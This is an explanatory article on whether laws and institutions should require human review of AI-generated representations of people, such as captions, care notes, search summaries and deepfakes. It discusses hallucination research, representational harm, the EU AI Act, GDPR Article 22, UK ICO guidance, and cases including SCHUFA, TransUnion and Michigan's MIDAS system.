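# Required human review of AI-generated representations of people

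## Representations of people and decisions about them

Required human review of AI-generated representations of people means that a person must check certain AI outputs about people before anyone relies on them. Some places have this rule, and in others it is only a proposal. The outputs include photo captions, drafts of police reports and care records, answers to questions about named individuals, and synthetic images and voices. Supporters want the check because these outputs can be wrong about someone who never sees them. Critics say that checking is slow and expensive, and that checkers often miss the errors.

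Helen Marsh, an invented example, is a 78-year-old retired doctor. Her old hospital puts a photograph of its anniversary party online, and software captions it "a nurse talking to two men". After she has a fall, a caseworker visits her at home, and an AI tool turns the recording of the visit into a draft note on her needs. A neighbour types her name into a search engine and gets a paragraph about her that a language model wrote from web pages. Then a video appears that shows her recommending a pill for joint pain, in her own voice, though she never recorded it.

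All four outputs are representations of a person because they describe or show what Helen is like or what she did or said. She asked for none of them and may never see the note or the search answer.

A decision grants or refuses her something, such as ten hours of home care a week from the council. None of the four representations does this. She will normally hear about a decision and know roughly what it was for. A representation has no fixed use, so the caseworker's note may influence this month's decision about home care, next year's reassessment, and a hospital's view of whether she can safely go home alone. The people who make those later decisions may never have met her.

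In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that Google's "AI overview", the generated summary that can appear above search results, had described him as a sex offender. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), he found out when a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. It later apologised publicly. In a newspaper interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he worried that promoters might have read the same claim and decided not to call him. He sued Google for $1.5 million but ended the suit on July 29, 2026, according to Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

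Scores are hard to separate from the decisions they inform. A credit score describes a borrower, so it is a representation, but lenders build it for one kind of decision. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, use this point to distinguish older predictive systems from generative ones. A predictive system represents people only in narrow terms, such as creditworthiness or risk of reoffending, while a single language model can describe the same woman as a patient, a tenant, a parent or a voter, in whatever tone the user asks for. Research on fairness in AI concentrated on decisions for years. Engelmann and Susser think that focus was reasonable while most high-stakes systems made predictions, but they argue that it no longer is.

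### How software produces these outputs

An image classifier assigns labels to a photograph and gives each label a confidence score. Suppose that for Helen's photograph it returns "person" at 0.99, "nurse" at 0.83 and "doctor" at 0.41, and that "nurse" is wrong. The developer sets a confidence threshold, which is the minimum score a label needs to be shown. With a threshold of 0.8, "nurse" is shown. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes it, but also removes many correct labels from other photographs.

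Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, point out that Google claimed its image-tagging service reported separate values for a label's relevance and the system's confidence in it, but the two values were the same. A high confidence score was therefore no evidence that the label was worth mentioning. A confidence threshold also can't fix a bad list of labels, because a classifier whose only options are "man" and "woman" can be very confident about someone who is neither.

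In the captioning system that Wang and colleagues studied, a vision model first turns the photograph into labels and a numerical encoding of what it depicts. A language model then uses both to write the caption one word at a time, with each word depending on the words before it. (Newer systems often do all of this in one model.) Errors can enter at either stage. The vision model might register a football only when a masculine-looking person is standing next to it, or the language model, after writing "A woman", might continue with whatever stereotype its training text made likely. Because the vocabulary is open, nobody can list every harmful caption in advance.

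Language models on their own have a different weakness. They learn the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text, which makes them fluent even on subjects that text barely covered. This produces hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the model's sources do not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples involving its first author, Adam Kalai. A leading open model was asked three times for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Three popular chatbots, answering without searching the web, each invented a different title for his dissertation.

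Their explanation starts from an easier task: sorting plausible statements into true and false, where half of the statements are true. They show that any model's rate of false output is tied to how badly the same model would do at this sorting:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In this bound, err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is its error rate at sorting true statements from false ones. |V|/|E| is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones, which is very small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only guess whether a birthday that wasn't in its training data is correct. Its err_iiv is then close to one half,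 and the bound puts err close to one.

A related result concerns facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays there appear exactly once, a model that has completed only that first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The web repeats a film star's birthday thousands of times and Helen's perhaps once, so a model answering from memory should be least reliable about people like her, and few readers could correct its errors about them.

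Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Many products now look up documents before they answer, so they depend less on memory. A tool that drafts a care note, for example, works from a recording of the visit. This makes invented details less likely but doesn't rule them out. Social Work Today reports a social worker's account of a transcription tool that recorded suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned.

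Image generators learn from pictures paired with descriptions and produce new pictures to fit a request. When a request leaves details open, the generator fills them in with whatever was common in its training data. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of how image generators fail users in the Global South, found that the generators often replaced culturally specific objects with the nearest Western equivalent. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, noted that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies.

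Voice generators can copy a particular person's voice from a recording and use it to speak any text. The video of Helen is false because it shows an event that did not happen, even if it reproduces her face and voice perfectly. A better likeness makes the false event more believable.

### Four faults

Helen's outputs could go wrong about her in at least four ways, and a checker would need something different to catch each one.

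The most obvious fault in an AI-generated representation of a person is a factual error. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that ChatGPT told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. No such crime had taken place, which a checker with reliable records and enough time could establish.

Confusion with another person is harder to spot, because the underlying story may be accurate. MacIsaac said the claims about him came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot linked a retired journalist to crimes he had only reported on, and published his address and phone number. A checker who compared such an answer with its source would find a genuine article, a genuine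 crime and the right surname, but would still have to find out whether the article is about the same man, because the wording of the answer doesn't show this.

AI-generated representations can also demean or stereotype people. Helen's caption is a realistic example. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that some image-tagging systems systematically label female doctors as nurses. The paper also discusses the case in which Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Any reviewer would reject that tag. But some systems tend to tag men with their professions and women with their looks, and each of those tags may be correct. Someone approving the photographs one at a time has no reason to object, because the pattern is visible only across many of them.

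The last fault is an identity category that the subject would not choose. A gender classifier with two labels will put a non-binary person under one of them, and as Wang and colleagues note, this can happen without the person's consent or even knowledge. Even an accurate category can have this fault. Helen has walked with a stick since her fall, and "disabled woman" might fit some official definition of disability but still be a description she would never use. Only Helen can decide that, and nobody at the hospital has asked her.

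The faults overlap, of course. "Nurse" is a stereotype and also a false fact.

### Representational harm

Some of this damage is called representational harm. Katzman and colleagues, building on earlier work by Solon Barocas and others, describe representational harms as effects on people's beliefs and attitudes about social groups, which in turn affect those groups' standing in society. They distinguish four types. A system can *stereotype* a group, *demean* it, *erase* it by failing to recognise its members or the things that matter to them, or *reify* it by treating a shifting social category as a fixed natural fact that a camera can detect.

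This definition is about groups. Katzman and colleagues say that representational harms are not harms to specific individuals, and they treat the denial of self-identification as a separate, individual harm that can lead to the other kinds. Wang and colleagues count it as a fifth type. On the strict definition, what happened to Holmen was not a representational harm, because it didn't make people think worse of Norwegians. His complaint is closer to defamation, and a review requirement based only on the fairness literature could miss cases like his.

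Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, also distinguish what a system does from the effects of doing it. On their account, a system stereotypes when it presents the members of a group as alike, as different from outsiders, and as authentic members because they have the trait in question. The harm is the effect, which is to further entrench an unjust social hierarchy. They hold that this effect occurs when the system generates the output, and that the output may also affect readers' beliefs then or later. That timing is hard to accept for a caption that a checker deletes before anyone else has read it. Review before release can prevent the harm if it occurs mostly through readers, but not if generating the output causes it.

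There is also disagreement about what reviewers should check. Engelmann and Susser argue that accuracy is the wrong standard for portrayals of groups, because groups have no agreed boundaries, their members disagree about what represents them well, and an accurate portrayal can still help keep people subordinate. They would ask whether a portrayal leaves people able to take part in society as equals. This is persuasive for groups, but it would be hard for a reviewer to apply to dozens of captions in a few hours. For claims about a named person, accuracy is the main standard, because a claim such as that Holmen killed his sons is either true or false.

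Representational harm is usually contrasted with *allocative* harm, the loss of a job, a home, a loan or a benefit. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted allocative harms into lost opportunities and lost money. These losses are easier to count than a decline in a group's standing, which is one reason research on decisions has advanced further than research on representations. But representational harm can lead to allocative harm, and not always in the obvious way.

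In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used software to make gender-swapped copies of assessments of 617 older people from a London council's care records. Four language models then summarised both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on his measures, but Google's Gemma did. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the otherwise identical record had "subsequent health complications". Gemma used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

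The models invented almost none of this. Rickman checked for made-up diagnoses and found 18 across all four models, out of about 1.6 million opportunities. The women's summaries were mostly true but left things out, and Gemma's language about women was less negative overall than its language about men. This could lead to women getting less care, because councils allocate care by need and a more negative record makes a stronger case for it. Rickman did not measure whether anyone received less care as a result, and he accepts that a face-to-face assessment should correct some of the impression. Both newer models were small ones from 2024, so his counts are no guide to the products that councils buy now, but descriptions could affect care in the same way whatever the counts are.

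Which of these outputs, if any, should law or institutional rules require a person to check? The answer may differ among the four about Helen. A caseworker who was in the room can compare the draft note with what she remembers. The search company has never met Helen and generates its paragraph the moment her neighbour asks for it, while whoever made the video knew it was false.

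## What human oversight must include to count

If a new rule said only that "a person must check" Helen's care note, her protection would depend heavily on how people interpreted it. Her caseworker could meet it by reading the note before filing it. An auditor who reads one note in fifty might also claim to meet it, and so might an office that looks into a note when someone complains.

| Form of oversight | Who acts | When | Power over the output |
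|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | A person assigned to check the output, such as the caseworker | Before anyone relies on it | Can change or stop it |
| Sample review | Auditors or quality staff | Usually afterwards, on a selection of outputs | Can correct the outputs in the sample and have the system changed |
| Live monitoring | An operator who watches the system | While it runs | Can override an output or halt the system |
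| Review on complaint | Staff who handle objections | After someone objects | Can correct or withdraw it, but can't undo what readers have already done |
| Sign-off | A named person | At the end of a check | Answers for the output; any power to change it comes from the person's job |

Sample review is the best of these for finding patterns, such as captions that mention men's professions and women's looks, but it doesn't help Helen if her note is not in the sample. Live monitoring works for obvious failures, such as a system suddenly producing nonsense, but an operator watching hundreds of captions go by is unlikely to notice that one describes a retired doctor as a nurse. Review on complaint depends on the subject finding out about the error, and MacIsaac found out only when his concert was cancelled.

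A person can sign off on a check without having done it. The sign-off is still useful, because everyone then knows whom to ask when the output turns out to be wrong.

### What a checker needs

A person in any of these roles may still be unable to catch an error. The legal texts mostly require the checker to have authority, knowledge and access to the underlying material, and contain much less about the time needed for the check.

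The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, addresses reviewers' authority most directly. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it asks that reviewers have the discretion and authority to alter a decision, and that they act before the organisation applies it. Formal authority may not be enough if, for example, a manager questions every edit a caseworker makes. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that reviewers need to be confident that they won't be penalised for overriding the system.

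Oversight rules refer to two kinds of knowledge. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers knowledge of the AI system: what it can and can't do, how to interpret its output, and how easily people fall into automation bias. The Commission's guidance on published text, discussed below, calls for knowledge of the subject matter. Whoever checks Helen's note needs some of both, because a caseworker who knows her well may not know that a transcription tool can insert suicidal thoughts into a record, and an engineer who knows about that flaw can't tell whether she mentioned such thoughts.

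The checker also needs something to compare the output with. Under the ICO's draft, the checker should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. For Helen's note, that means the recording or a good memory of the visit. A manager who sees only the finished note can judge little beyond whether it is plausible and well written. The vaguer summaries of women in Rickman's study could easily pass that check, because only someone with the full record could see what they left out.

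Neither Article 14 nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum review time for each item. But the other conditions imply one, because access to a recording does not help a reviewer who has no time to play it.

### The Commission's definition for published text

The fullest definition of human review in these texts applies only to text that organisations and professionals generate or alter with AI and publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required them to label this text unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

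The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) state that this exception requires either human review or editorial control. Human review is the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and it must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can in practice approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds.

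The guidelines also list what does not count: spell-checking and other purely formal checks, quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content, the mere existence of an editorial policy, and automated review. In one of their examples, a public safety warning written by AI qualifies because an official approves it before it goes out under the agency's responsibility. In another, a set of articles does not qualify because a second AI system edits them and a human editor then looks only at the grammar.

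Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication, including for the review. The publisher should make the responsible person, organisation or role easy to identify and contact, for example by naming it in a website's terms or a magazine's imprint.

The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after sign-off. Suppose a local newspaper has an AI-drafted article on cuts to home care. The editor checks the facts, phones Helen, and approves a sentence that calls her a retired doctor. An AI tool then shortens the article for the website and changes "doctor" to "nurse". The newspaper now has to label the text or have somebody check it again. If the tool had only moved a comma, the exception would probably still apply, since the guidelines refer to "substantive" intervention, but they don't define exactly which changes are substantive.

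Review remains optional. The newspaper could skip the checks, print the article with a label and comply fully with Article 50(4), although it might still face a defamation claim. The law firm Paul Weiss notes more generally that Article 50 requires transparency about AI and does not restrict what people use it for. The exception gives publishers an incentive to review, because a real review lets them drop the label. The definition of review has to be strict because readers of an unlabelled article have no sign that AI wrote it, so a sham review leaves them worse off than a label with no review.

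Penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Publishers can sign a voluntary code of practice. According to Paul Weiss, signatories need documented workflows and can't simply assert that a review took place.

The exception is narrow. If Helen lived in the EU, it would probably apply to none of the four outputs about her. The care note is unpublished. The caption hardly concerns a matter of public interest. The guidelines exclude a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, and the neighbour's paragraph looks similar. The video is a deep fake, and human review does not remove the duty to label those. The European Commission also states that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, the definition is a good starting point for anyone writing a review rule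 for other outputs.

### Human involvement in decisions

Human involvement also matters under other laws that restrict decisions made by software alone. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

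Under this scheme, a human can be involved before or after the decision. If someone is genuinely involved beforehand, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The 2017 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, quoted in Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), require this involvement to be more than "a token review". If no one is involved beforehand and the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention afterwards and contest the result, so this review depends on a complaint. According to an ICO post, the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU regulators, wants this later reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision.

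Under Article 22, an organisation that fits none of the exceptions must either involve a person or stop. This isn't an outright order for prior review, but in practice it can amount to one. The most expensive example is Uber, the ride-hailing company, which the Dutch regulator fined €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and a duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The regulator's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

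The UK has moved away from this model and now relies less on prior review and more on review on complaint. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Organisations may let software alone take significant decisions in most cases, with tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond, and provide human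 intervention on request.

What counts as "meaningful" human involvement is still not settled, and ministers can make regulations specifying which cases qualify. Under the ICO's draft guidance, occasional spot checks don't count, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since that happens long before it evaluates anyone. The draft's example of meaningful involvement is a human resources manager who reviews the data from a clocking-in system and then chooses to issue a warning for lateness. The ICO plans to base a statutory code on this guidance, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

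The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

California's regulations on automated decisions set three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. These conditions are close to the ICO's list. The duty to analyse other information is valuable because a reviewer who reads only the output has little to check it against. State officials approved the rules on 23 September 2025, but Rijo notes that the duties on automated decisions do not start until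 1 January 2027.

### Article 14 and the two-person rule

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act calls high-risk. These include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

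Article 14 mostly describes live monitoring. It gives overseers the power to reject any output but doesn't require them to approve each one, and the amount of oversight it requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

It is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. If such a system reports that a woman at a railway station is Helen Marsh, that representation of her may be wrong. The organisation using the system may not act on the match or base any decision on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

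This rule is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring review of a representation in advance. But it requires review only before someone acts on a match, so the system can produce and store the match without anyone looking at it. EU or national law can also waive the two checks as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match may do the most damage. The two people need not be very independent, either. Under Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. The requirement that they verify the match "separately" therefore matters a lot, because a colleague who sees the operator's tick and adds another has not verified anything.

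The two-person rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it along with the rest of Article 14. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement bodies. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus did not postpone the labelling duty for published text.

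### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 and its counterparts in the UK and California apply to decisions, but a representation can count as one. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be a decision. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

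The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant. The Court concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

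The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it produced the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know. The ruling closes that gap. It also describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if no affected person objects.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The ruling might therefore not cover a score that banks treated as one factor among many. The legal status of a representation thus depends partly on the people who receive it, whom its producer may not control.

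Suppose again that Helen lives in the EU, and that a panel allocates her home care after reading only an AI summary of her record. The panel nearly always follows the level of need the summary describes. The Court's reasoning would fit quite well, because software would be evaluating her health, which the GDPR lists among the subjects of profiling, and the panel would be drawing strongly on the result. But strong reliance would be harder to prove than with a credit score, because a low score leads directly to a refusal, while the phrase "complex needs" does not lead directly to ten hours of care a week. The case would be weaker still if a caseworker corrected the summary using her own knowledge of Helen. A plain transcript of the visit would probably not qualify at all, because it doesn't evaluate anything about her.

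SCHUFA is harder to apply to MacIsaac's case, where a court would have to go well beyond the ruling to treat Google's summary as a decision. The ruling concerns the use of a score to start, carry out or end a contract, and cancelling a concert looks like ending one. However, one organiser acted on the summary once, there was no settled practice of following such summaries, and Google did not supply the summary as an assessment of performers.

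The ICO's draft might give him a better argument in the UK. It defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. It says a significant decision can affect reputation, among other things, and gives the example of automated scoring that influences trust ratings or professional standing. A generated paragraph that wrongly calls a man a sex offender affects his standing at least as much, but the draft doesn't discuss such a case.

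The test of strong reliance would probably miss many harmful representations, even on a generous reading. Helen's note might slightly influence several later decisions. No single reader would draw strongly on it, but an error in it could harm her each time. A rule aimed at representations would have to address this weak, repeated influence directly.

### Three hard cases

A quality officer who reads Helen's draft note and can comment on it, but can't edit it or hold it back, fails the ICO's test and California's, since both require authority to change the outcome. The officer passes the test for the intelligence services, because a comment is an opportunity to influence the outcome. The Commission's definition of human review doesn't mention a power to change the text, and it gives academic peer review as an example, where reviewers normally advise an editor who decides.

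That is defensible in publishing, where someone with editorial responsibility will answer for ignoring good advice. A council's filing system has no such person unless the council appoints one. The officer's comments should count as part of prior review only if the note can't be used until someone with authority has considered them. In that case, the review that counts is done by the person with authority, and the officer supplies information.

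An AI system that checks another AI system's work can't satisfy any of these tests on its own. The European Commission expressly rules out automated review, and the ICO asks what "a human" did. A second system could still be very useful for comparing every sentence of Helen's note with the recording and marking the unsupported ones, so that the caseworker could listen to those passages. But if the caseworker checks nothing else, the notes that the software passes would reach the file without human review, which is the same reason spot checks fail the ICO's test.

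Requiring a human reviewer is more than a formality, because these laws are meant to keep a person answerable for what happens to Helen as well as to prevent errors. The second system may well catch more errors than a tired clerk and so keep her safer, but software can't lose its job or explain itself to a court, so a legislature that wants someone to be answerable has to require a person. If it wants only accuracy, it should require a low error rate and let organisations decide how to reach it, including by using software as the reviewer.

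In the last case, a clerk approves 400 items an hour, which leaves nine seconds for each if the clerk takes no breaks. That is long enough to reject a racist photo tag, but not to find out whether the woman in the photograph is a doctor or whether Holmen was ever convicted of anything. Review at this speed would therefore fail the Commission's minimum of fact-checking for almost any text that makes claims about a person.

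The clerk's agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems. If the system is right 99 times in 100, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 396 of the 400 items. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree and also cannot show that they have genuinely assessed the outputs. The law may then treat their decisions as solely automated. Records matter because routine agreement alone does not fit that description. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved. A useful record would show which sources the clerk opened and what he or she changed.

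*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes ways inspectors could examine oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether it works. This clerk, who has a training certificate, written authority and a working "reject" button, might do well on a checklist. An inspector would learn more by timing the work, because if comparing one care note with its recording takes ten minutes, 400 of them take about 67 hours.

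## The argument for requiring review, premise by premise

A council that is short of caseworkers will want a good reason to have them spend ten minutes checking each care note against the recording. Supporters of compulsory review have two arguments. One depends on how often the outputs are wrong, and the other would apply even if they were nearly always right.

The argument from error has four premises:

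1. Some representations seriously harm people who did not request them and cannot object in time.
2. Automated production lets enough of these harmful errors through to matter.
3. A competent reviewer would stop many of them.
4. No cheaper measure would do as well.
5. Therefore, laws or institutions should require prior review of those representations.

The conclusion applies only to representations for which all four premises hold, so someone can accept required review for accusations of crime and reject it for holiday photographs.

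### TransUnion and the unsent letter

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the credit agency TransUnion's report carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The dealer refused to sell him the car because, a salesperson said, he was "on a terrorist list", according to *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

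TransUnion sold these alerts as an add-on to its ordinary reports. Its software compared only first and last names. If one Joe Smith was on the Treasury's list, the software flagged every Joe Smith in TransUnion's files. *Privacy Standing* (Schwartz, 2024) quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's observation that the company did not compare birth dates, middle initials or Social Security numbers, which credit agencies routinely use to verify their data.

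Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to make reports accurate, and awarded each person about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total. An appeal court cut the total to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of these people could not claim damages in a federal court.

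To sue in federal court, a person must have "standing", which requires a concrete harm. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people to businesses, and the Court compared this to defamation, a harm that courts have long recognised. The false flags on the other 6,332 people had stayed in TransUnion's files during the period the lawsuit covered. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared these flags to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, writing that "a letter that is not sent does not harm anyone".

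His comparison suggests a serious objection to premise 1. Perhaps all the damage comes from people who act on a representation, such as the car dealer. In that case lawmakers should regulate the dealer's refusal, not the file.

Justice Elena Kagan, one of the four dissenters, asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. A letter in a drawer is harmless largely because its writer has decided not to send it, but TransUnion kept its files to sell them. Schwartz adds that Congress passed the Act in 1970 because credit agencies were moving their paper records into computer databases, and that Congress meant to regulate how agencies kept information as well as how they passed it on.

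A false record can also change what its subject does. Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, point out that a sensible person who knows about an error in her credit report will put off applying for a loan until the agency corrects it. Someone whom a report lists as a potential terrorist may not bother to apply for a job. Both lose something even though no lender or employer has read their reports. Thomas also thought the distress was obvious, writing that "one need only tap into common sense" to see that such a letter is harmful.

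He could mention a letter because the 6,332 files were not really unread. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) reports that TransUnion had sent everyone in the class a mailing about a potential match. The majority did not count disclosure to the people the files described.

Thomas argued mainly that the 6,332 could sue because TransUnion had violated a right that Congress gave each of them personally. When the United States was founded, he wrote, a landowner could sue a trespasser without proving any damage, and the first Congress let copyright holders sue without showing that they had lost money. Unlike Thomas, Kagan thought that a plaintiff always needs some concrete harm, but she thought courts should usually defer to Congress about what counts as one.

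It is hard to find any harm in a false flag if nobody reads the file, the subject never hears of the flag, and the agency later deletes it. The majority seems right about that situation, although few of the 6,332 were in it. Thomas may still be right that the agency wronged the subject, but premise 1 is about harm. The premise requires only *some* harmful representations, and the 1,853 reports that businesses received are enough.

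The ruling also concerned damages, which compensate people for past harm. Prior review happens before a false statement reaches anyone, when it is easiest to correct. Even the majority accepted that a risk of future harm can justify a court order to prevent that harm. If reviewers had checked each alert just before TransUnion sold the report, they would have had to examine 1,853 files instead of 8,185, and each error they caught would have kept a false alert from reaching a business.

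Premise 1 also requires that people cannot object in time. Ramirez learned of the alert when the dealership refused to sell him the car. He then asked TransUnion for his file, and the company sent a copy without the alert. A second mailing mentioned the alert but omitted the summary of his rights that the law required. The majority called these failures "formatting errors" and found that the other members of the class had not shown any harm from them. But the Court accepted that the disclosure rules were meant to let people correct their files before anyone else saw them.

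The case also helps explain why review might have to be compulsory. A company that lost money whenever it described someone wrongly would check without being told to. But Schwartz describes people like Ramirez as the credit agencies' product, since the clients are the businesses that buy the reports. Thomas noted the odd result that a dealer who paid for an alert and never received it could sue TransUnion for the loss, while most of the people it had falsely flagged could not. Those people may still be able to sue in state courts. A legal duty to review claims before publishing them, however, raises press-freedom objections that a duty on credit agencies does not.

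### Error rates, reviewers and cheaper fixes

Michigan's unemployment agency is an extreme example for premise 2. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the agency's automated system, MIDAS, which flagged people for benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong.

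MIDAS was an unusually bad system, and AI has improved enormously since. A critic of premise 2 can fairly say that a review rule written for this year's error rate may remain in force long after most of the errors are gone. The critic can add that people also write false things about each other, and hardly anyone proposes having a second person review every note a caseworker writes herself.

The first of these points is partly right. Suppose a large county files 50,000 AI-drafted care notes a year and one in 500 contains a seriously false statement. That is 100 notes a year, and a better model that cuts the rate to one in 5,000 would still leave ten. Whether ten such notes justify 50,000 checks depends on what a check costs, and at some error rate the checks will no longer be justified. So premise 2 needs evidence for each kind of output, and regulators should expect it to stop holding for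 some of them.

The comparison with human authors is less convincing. A caseworker who types her own note was in the room and has thought about each sentence. If software drafts the note and she files it unread, nobody has done that thinking, and prior review would only restore it. Software also repeats its mistakes. TransUnion's matching rule confused all the Joe Smiths, whereas one careless clerk might confuse two.

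Automation bias is a familiar objection to premise 3. A reviewer who has seen a thousand correct drafts may stop reading carefully and miss a false one. *Putting a human in the loop* reports that adding a person to an automated system made people more willing to use it but made its decisions less accurate.

Premise 3 has to be about the reviewers whom councils and companies will actually employ, with the time and records those reviewers will have. If anyone who misses obvious errors is counted as not competent, the premise becomes true by definition and gives no reason for a law.

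The Michigan audit gives some support to both sides. It found that 44% of the fraud findings a person had reviewed were wrong, compared with 93% of those no one had reviewed. This was not an experiment, and the cases that reached a person may already have been different. If the reviewers did cause the difference, they prevented a great deal of harm but still let through many false accusations. Michigan later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

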